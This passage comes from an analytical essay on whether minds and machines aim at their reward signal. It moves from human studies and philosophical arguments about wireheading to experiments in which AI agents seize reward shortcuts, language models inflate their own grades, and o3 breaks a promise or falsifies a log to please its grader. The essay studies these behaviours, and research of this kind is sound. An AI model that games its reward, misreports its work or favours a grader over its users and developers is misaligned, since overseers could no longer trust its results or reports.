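Juechems and Summerfield support the theory with an experiment in which people managed a virtual zoo. On each trial they chose between offers of lions and elephants, and their earnings depended on whichever animal they had fewer of, so someone with two lions and six elephants earned two units. People's choices depended about equally on the size of the offers and on which animal they lacked. Activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how much a choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. This is consistent with the brain measuring distance from a goal. But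 people earned money for keeping the numbers balanced, so their ultimate goal may have been the money, as Juechems and Summerfield partly concede.

Molinaro and Collins go further and define reward as a signal of how well a person is doing by her current goal. In their example, a runner's satisfaction with a marathon depends on the time she was aiming for. They also report that people can immediately treat a new and meaningless outcome as a reward, and learn from it, if it matches a goal they have just adopted. In another study, people set off towards one of two equally distant targets, and a disruption then moved them nearer to the other. Switching would have been quicker, but they usually kept to their original target. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly suggest in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that such persistence helps people stay motivated when there is no immediate, tangible reward.

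These findings show that goals can change what people find rewarding, which is hard for the short-list version of nativism to explain. They are weaker evidence about ultimate goals, since people in experiments usually adopt a goal because someone has asked them to, and their ultimate goal may be to be helpful or to get paid.

The most serious difficulty is explaining where goals come from. If people choose goals for the reward they will bring, and reward is progress towards a goal, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield admit this and say they do not know how people arrive at their goals. They suggest that simple needs may lead to more complex goals, and that friends and advertising also influence people's goals. Molinaro and Collins accept the circularity and think it may explain some habits and addictions, since reaching a goal makes a person more likely to choose it again.

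De Font-Reaulx makes this point with a regress argument. Acquiring a new ultimate goal looks like learning, and learning needs something to aim at, which is what an ultimate goal was supposed to provide. Sripada argues more generally that the standard by which a learner improves cannot be a product of that learning. Adding a higher standard for choosing between standards raises the same problem again. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, propose that people choose goals partly by how much they are learning. This may well be true, but people would then value learning before they had chosen a goal, and nativists could add it to their list.

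A better reply is that not every change in goals has to be an improvement by some earlier standard. A gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, usually its mother, without comparing candidates. If people acquire some attachments in a similar way, or by copying their parents, the regress never starts. Some ultimate goals would then be partly accidental, as Juechems and Summerfield suspect. But this would not explain how people revise their goals for good reasons.

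De Font-Reaulx also doubts that a goal such as proving Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, can play the same role in the mind as a need for calories. The formula shows one reason for doubt, since the body can measure how much water it lacks, but nobody knows how far a mathematician is from a proof that may not exist.

### Reward as evidence

On De Font-Reaulx's own view, which he calls evidentialism, the mind learns from the innate reward signal but aims at something else, which he calls basic value. The signal is evidence of how much basic value there is. He compares this to seeing how far away a tree is. Light from the tree produces a signal in the retina, and the brain uses that signal to estimate a fact about the tree, its distance, rather than a fact about the retina.

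Suppose Marta joins a choir and is undecided about whether singing is good, so her belief that it is starts at 0.5. If it is good, her brain will produce a reward signal at a rehearsal with probability 0.9. If it is not, some other cause, such as the biscuits, will produce one with probability 0.2. When the signal comes, Bayes' rule gives:

P(good | signal) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

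A second signal would raise her belief to 0.95. Now suppose that she learns that an electrode was on during the first rehearsal. It would have produced the signal whether or not singing was good, so both probabilities are 1 and her belief stays at 0.5. If she thinks there was an even chance that the electrode was on, she should discount the signal only in part:

| What Marta knows | Chance of a signal if singing is good | Chance of a signal if it is not | Belief after the signal |
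|---|---|---|---|
| No electrode was on | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| An electrode may have been on | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| An electrode was on | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Statisticians call this "explaining away". The forum post *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* applies it to disgust. In its example, someone tries escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae, and is disgusted. He knows any insect in his mouth would disgust him, so he takes his disgust as weak evidence about whether he values the dish, and partly overrides it.

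The same reasoning applies to the surgeon's offer, because the electrode would produce an enormous signal even if a wired-up life were worthless. The promise of that signal therefore gives Marta no reason to think such a life is good, while she has years of ordinary evidence that life with her daughter is good. De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead, because wireheading would mean deliberately producing misleading evidence about what it was aiming at.

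Evidentialism allows the brain to use a simpler learning rule than Bayes' rule. Under some technical assumptions, temporal-difference learning will also arrive at the right values if the signal is correct on average. It will fail if the signal is consistently biased, as in de Font-Reaulx's example of a learner whose true target is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. People can correct some of these errors by thinking. De Font-Reaulx describes wanting a doughnut, reading that it contains 600 calories, and wanting it less.

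People can crave something even when they know where the signal came from. The woman with the dial knew that a device was producing her sensations and still wanted more current. De Font-Reaulx can answer that reward signals act before reflection, so a craving can persist as an optical illusion does. But many people learn to disregard an illusion almost at once, whereas smokers can spend years trying to disregard an urge. Reflection must therefore have much less control over the brain's value estimates than the worked example suggests.

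A hedonist can raise the deeper objection that the electrode causes real pleasure, even if its signal may be misleading evidence about choirs. If pleasure has basic value, the electrode directly supplies something of basic value. Suppose Marta assigns probability p to the view that only pleasure has basic value. If that view is true, the electrode is worth 100 to her, and otherwise it is worth nothing. Ordinary life is worth 10 either way. The electrode's expected value is 100p, so she should accept it if p is greater than 0.1. Evidentialism therefore predicts refusal only for people who are already fairly sure that pleasure is not all that matters.

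It is also unclear what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and denies that it has to be a moral fact about the world. He imagines Kurt, who aims at holiness in everything he does. Psychologists could explain Kurt's behaviour even if nothing in the world is holy. That seems right, and it explains why a fake miracle would not interest Kurt. But a tape measure can show that someone has misjudged the distance to a tree, and Kurt has no comparable way to check his judgments of holiness. Without some fact about what is holy, it is hard to say that a fake miracle has misled him rather than failed a test he happens to apply.

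Carruthers argues that pleasure represents adaptive value, roughly what was good for survival and reproduction. This could give the estimates something to be right or wrong about. The pleasure of sugar is usually accurate, because sugar usually does feed the body, and the electrode's pleasure would be false. But people go on enjoying a diet drink when they know it contains no energy, and few regard its sweetness as a trick they ought to see through. If they are aiming at something other than adaptive value, it is still unclear what makes their estimates correct.

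Sripada's argument about learning also bears on evidentialism. He likens a learner's reward function to the fixed standard of accuracy by which beliefs improve, rather than to a person's starting beliefs, which enough evidence can correct. De Font-Reaulx can agree, since he also holds that the target never changes. But Marta's calculation used two further numbers, 0.9 and 0.2, for how strongly a signal points to value. She could not have learned both from experience without already having some evidence of what is good. At least part of the link between signals and value must therefore be innate, which brings back some of nativism.

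### Telling the accounts apart

All of these theories can be made to fit a refusal, so researchers would need a choice for which the theories predict different outcomes. Suppose volunteers agree to take a drug on unspecified days, and the researchers use it to make an unfamiliar activity, such as bell-ringing, more enjoyable. The researchers then tell them what the drug did and let them choose between more bell-ringing without it, the drug alone, and an ordinary afternoon.

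| Account | What volunteers should choose once they know |
|---|---|
| Morillo, or nativism about the signal | The drug alone |
| Schroeder or Pober | Bell-ringing, until it disappoints them |
| Goal-based view | Bell-ringing, if they have made a goal of doing it well |
| Evidentialism | An ordinary afternoon, unless they think pleasure has basic value |

The results would need careful interpretation, since volunteers might give up bell-ringing because they resent the manipulation. A comparison group should therefore be told the same story, but about a drug that had no effect. People may also differ in which of these ways they work, or work in more than one.

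About half of Hindriks and Douven's respondents said they would take the experience pill, even though they knew the pill would cause the pleasure. If most people treated artificial pleasure only as misleading evidence about something else, far fewer should have said they would take it.

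## Do artificial learners seek their reward signal?

Nobody has offered volunteers the bell-ringing drug, but computer scientists can run similar experiments on machines. They can build a learner, choose what counts as reward, and see what it does when it can get the reward without doing the task.

AI researchers also cite people's refusal to wirehead as evidence about machines. If people can learn from reward without making it their main goal, a machine may do the same and come to care about its task instead. Turner makes a similar argument, but he thinks people are also the best evidence against it. Some people pursue drugs above everything else, and many others seem to value reward a little.

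### The older prediction

Researchers had often predicted that a capable enough learner would take over its own reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program tries to win, but a more intelligent one finds that it could make its sensors always report 1. If it expects to win 60 per cent of its games and lose the rest, honest play yields an average reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per game, while the false report yields 1.

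A program that scored the position on the board instead of the sensor's report would gain nothing from a false report. Everitt and Hutter say that an agent that maximises reported reward would enter Nozick's experience machine, but one that scores the actual state of the world would not. They also simulated a reward-maximising agent that could choose among 20 situations, each combining one of five states of the world with one of four conditions of its sensor. The agent always chose a situation in which the sensor falsely reported the highest reward.

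Evidentialism treats reward as evidence of what is valuable, but that is not enough to prevent this. Suppose a chess program assigns a probability of ⅔ to its goal being to win and ⅓ to its goal being to lose. It can leave the game in a neutral position, worth 0 in either case, or lose while its sensor reports a reward of 1. If it values each outcome by what it will believe afterwards, it will lose on purpose, because after the false report it will believe that losing was the goal. By its present beliefs, losing is worth ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so it should choose the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter therefore let their agent take only actions that would not bias its evidence in this way.

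In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) demonstrated the older prediction with a program that runs simplified versions of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent. The agent searched a small maze for a tile that dispensed reward. Another tile would set every later reward to the largest number the program could safely handle, about 10¹⁶. The agent planned six moves ahead, and as soon as the second tile came within that range, it stopped searching and went straight there. Every action then brought the same reward, so the agent had no reason to do anything useful.

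These agents had reward as their goal because their designers had programmed them to predict the reward from each plan and choose the plan with the most. The agent in the maze could head for the second tile without having tried it first. The demonstration shows what a planner that seeks reward will do, but not that training with reward will produce such a planner. Turner accepts that AIXI would wirehead, but doubts that real learners come to resemble AIXI as they improve.

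### The button and the wire

In 2025, Steven Byrnes debated this question with a reader in the comments on his post *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He wrote the post in response to an essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton, who expect powerful future AI to learn mainly by reinforcement. Byrnes agreed with that forecast, but not with the claim that it would be straightforward to make such systems obey people or care about their welfare.

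Suppose a machine receives reward whenever someone presses a red button. Byrnes expects the machine to want the button pressed, because the press is a noticeable event that regularly comes just before the reward. It might even seize the button. But it would not necessarily want to activate the reward through the wire behind the button, however well it understood the wiring. Doing so would be bad by the machine's present goals and would also make it stop caring about the button.

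The reader thought this outcome depended on the machine having just the right level of intelligence. A stupid machine would be satisfied with a video of the button being pressed, a slightly cleverer one would care about the real button, and an even cleverer one would realise that the button mattered only because of the wire to the machine's reward circuit. Byrnes replied that the video would bring no reward, so a machine that kept learning would stop valuing it. He compared this to a depressed woman who soon stops playing jazz she used to love because it no longer gives her pleasure. He added that he considers himself fairly intelligent and still doesn't want to take highly addictive drugs.

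The first reply deals with the video but not the wire, because the wire would bring reward if the machine tried it. Byrnes agrees that trying it once could get the machine hooked. Until then, however, the machine evaluates the plan by what it has already learned to value.

The two disagreed most about what their own dislike of drugs showed. The reader reasoned that he did not want cocaine, so learning from reward during a lifetime could not fully explain human goals. He thought evolution had done much of the learning and had left people attached to the real world. Byrnes reasoned that the brain does learn from reward, so such learning does not have to make anyone want cocaine. He accepts that evolution supplied reflexes and innate drives, such as a fear of heights, but thinks people learn flexible behaviour that builds on those drives. Their dislike of drugs alone can't settle the disagreement,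 because both explanations predict it.

### Two experiments with a shortcut

In a newer experiment, language models could set their own reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit sums and summarise news articles in one sentence. In one condition, the model graded its own answers, and the grade was its reward. In the second, it graded itself under the same instructions, but its reward came from an outside measure of its accuracy. In the third, it received the outside reward and did not grade itself.

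When Llama's own grades determined its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside reward and no self-grading, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Llama overrated its summaries by about 0.55 even when its grades did not affect its reward, but the gap grew to about 0.92 when they did. The gap was smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20, perhaps because the right answer is clearer. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got 75 per cent of its sums right.

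Africa and Ting first prove that an agent that maximises reward will always prefer a guaranteed reward of 1 to honest work that earns less, and they say their results confirm this prediction. The models' behaviour matches it, but the training rule can explain that behaviour without such a preference. Africa and Ting used a policy-gradient method, so whenever a high grade brought more reward than usual, high grades became more likely. The model does not have to know that its grade is its reward, and the instructions did not distinguish the two self-grading conditions. The models may therefore have only repeated behaviour that earlier rewards had strengthened. The design also made the shortcut unavoidable, because the models had to grade themselves in every round.

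Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents a reward that they could not increase without limit. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small simulated world. They received a reward for reaching the goal and another for satisfying three artificial "needs": to see new views, pick up objects and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew with time. The reward for satisfying them resembles Juechems and Summerfield's proposal about human goals:

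reward = (sum of squared needs before) − (sum of squared needs afterwards)

The sum starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. As with prediction errors, the intermediate terms cancel when the rewards are added, so an agent can earn at most 0.75 from its needs in one attempt.

Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 training runs with this action learned to solve the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a second task, none of the 20 runs with the action succeeded, while all 20 without it did. In one setting of the first task, agents that could reset their needs did worse than agents that got no reward for needs. Only 1 of 20 runs succeeded with the reward and the reset action, compared with 11 with no reward for needs and 20 with the reward alone.

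In the same setting, Metoyer charged the agents for each use of the reset:

| Cost per reset | Runs that solved the task | Typical share of moves spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

He had predicted that, at a cost of 0.1, the agents would keep resetting their needs and fail the task, but every run succeeded.

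An agent that maximised reward would have solved the task. One reset at the start earns 0.75, and reaching the goal in 17 moves, a typical shortest route, earns another 0.98. The failing agents earned only about 0.7 in total. Their choices stayed close to random. An agent picking among its seven actions at random would reset on about 14 per cent of moves, and in the setting shown in the table the failing agents did so less often. They do not seem to have had reward as a goal, or even to have formed a strong habit of resetting.

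Metoyer suggests that random behaviour already kept the agents' needs low, and that frequent small rewards obscured the rare reward for reaching the goal. Agents reached the goal at least once in all but one of the 80 runs, usually early in training, but they learned from it in few runs. He did not test this explanation, and he used only one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings. One untested setting controls how strongly training encourages random behaviour, so the result might depend on it.

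### Do language models aim to please their graders?

A learner can get a perfect score in training while pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend. In one experiment, a program was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. To find out what a learner is pursuing, researchers need a situation in which its possible goals lead to different choices.

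Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI created such situations for language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its answers, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They further trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set said the reverse. They used documents rather than putting these claims in the model's instructions, where the model might recognise them as a test.

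The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. They tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, saved during reinforcement training for ability and before any safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
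|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when it believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. In coding tests where the grader's style preferences conflicted with those of users or developers, models also tended to follow the grader's preferences more as training went on. The team found a similar effect in another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and by 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

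The models did more than repeat rewarded actions. The documents changed their beliefs about the grader, and they changed their behaviour accordingly, although nobody had rewarded them for the new behaviour. But a model could want to please the grader without wanting the reward signal, just as a student may want her teacher's approval and not care about a mark that the school recorded by mistake. To separate the two, researchers would have to let a model choose between the grader's approval without the recorded reward and the recorded reward without approval, which Højmark and colleagues did not do.

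Their measure also doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The model's written reasoning may not settle this either. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post for OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya report that o3 reasoned more and more about rewards and oversight during the same stage of training. In one test it wrote about maximising its "final reward" and wanting to pass. But they warn that it may be hard to tell whether such reasoning reflects an ultimate goal or a means to one. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a follow-up post, describes chains of thought about what "they" would want the model to think they want, which allow almost any interpretation.

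Written reasoning is also an incomplete record. In a test of whether the model would falsify a log, the share of answers with this kind of reasoning fell from 54.9 per cent in the late version to 2.7 per cent in the released one, and falsification fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have acquired better motives, or it may have stopped writing the old ones down. On an impossible coding task, the share of answers with such reasoning fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. The reasoning was rare in ordinary use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 3 of every 10,000 ChatGPT replies they sampled.

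Some observers doubt that the behaviour reflects a goal at all. *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a forum post, says that Opus, a model made by Anthropic, fails to act on observations that should change its behaviour if it were trying to satisfy a user, or even to fool a dumb judge. According to the post, Opus seems instead to obey "an overpowering urge", like a smoker who hates cigarettes but lights one anyway. A reply cites the experiments by Højmark and colleagues as more rigorous evidence that models adapt to what they think the grader wants. The experiments are more rigorous, at least for o3, but a model that adapts in one kind of task may act from habit in another. Højmark and colleagues themselves treat reward-seeking as something that can vary with the situation.

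### How far can the comparison with people go?

Unlike a baby, which has no idea that it has a reward signal, a language model has read an enormous amount of text before reinforcement begins, including descriptions of exams, graders and reinforcement learning. Turner's 2022 argument assumed that a learner would have few thoughts about reward early in training, so there would be little for reward to strengthen. In 2025 he added a note conceding that he had not understood how reading could supply such thoughts from the start. He now thinks training on human feedback may well strengthen them, though he says only experiments can settle the matter.

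Byrnes's "finders keepers" idea suggests that the order matters because a thought that comes late gets no credit for a reward the learner already expects. If a model is already thinking about its grader when the first reward arrives, that thought can get credit too. If the model then meets thousands of different tasks, thinking about the grader may help in all of them. People's indifference to their dopamine is therefore weak evidence about such a model.

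Artificial learners can also make far more attempts than people. At one decision a day, the two-action learner typically took about eight years to try the wire. Each of Metoyer's training runs lasted two million steps, and the two-action learner would have about a 0.15 per cent chance (3,000 / 2,003,000) of making that many decisions without trying the wire. A simulated learner can also start again after a fatal mistake. A person who has avoided heroin all her life may have done so partly because she had few chances to try it.

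Other differences make machines less likely to get hooked. Developers often stop training a language model before they release it. If such a model later found a shortcut to a high score, the score would not change its settings, so one try could not hook it as heroin can hook a person. Developers can also keep a shortcut out of reach throughout training, whereas nobody can separate a person from their brain's reward system. Finally, pleasure is one of the main reasons a person has for accepting the electrode, and a machine might lack that reason. The r in a training program is a number, and nothing in these experiments suggests that receiving it feels good.

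Inherited aversions, on the other hand, may make people more resistant to wireheading than machines are. Evolution also gave people attachments that begin before they can understand an offer to wirehead. A machine has only what its designers and training give it. That could include an attachment to its task as strong as a parent's to a child, but we can't assume it will just because people refuse wireheading.
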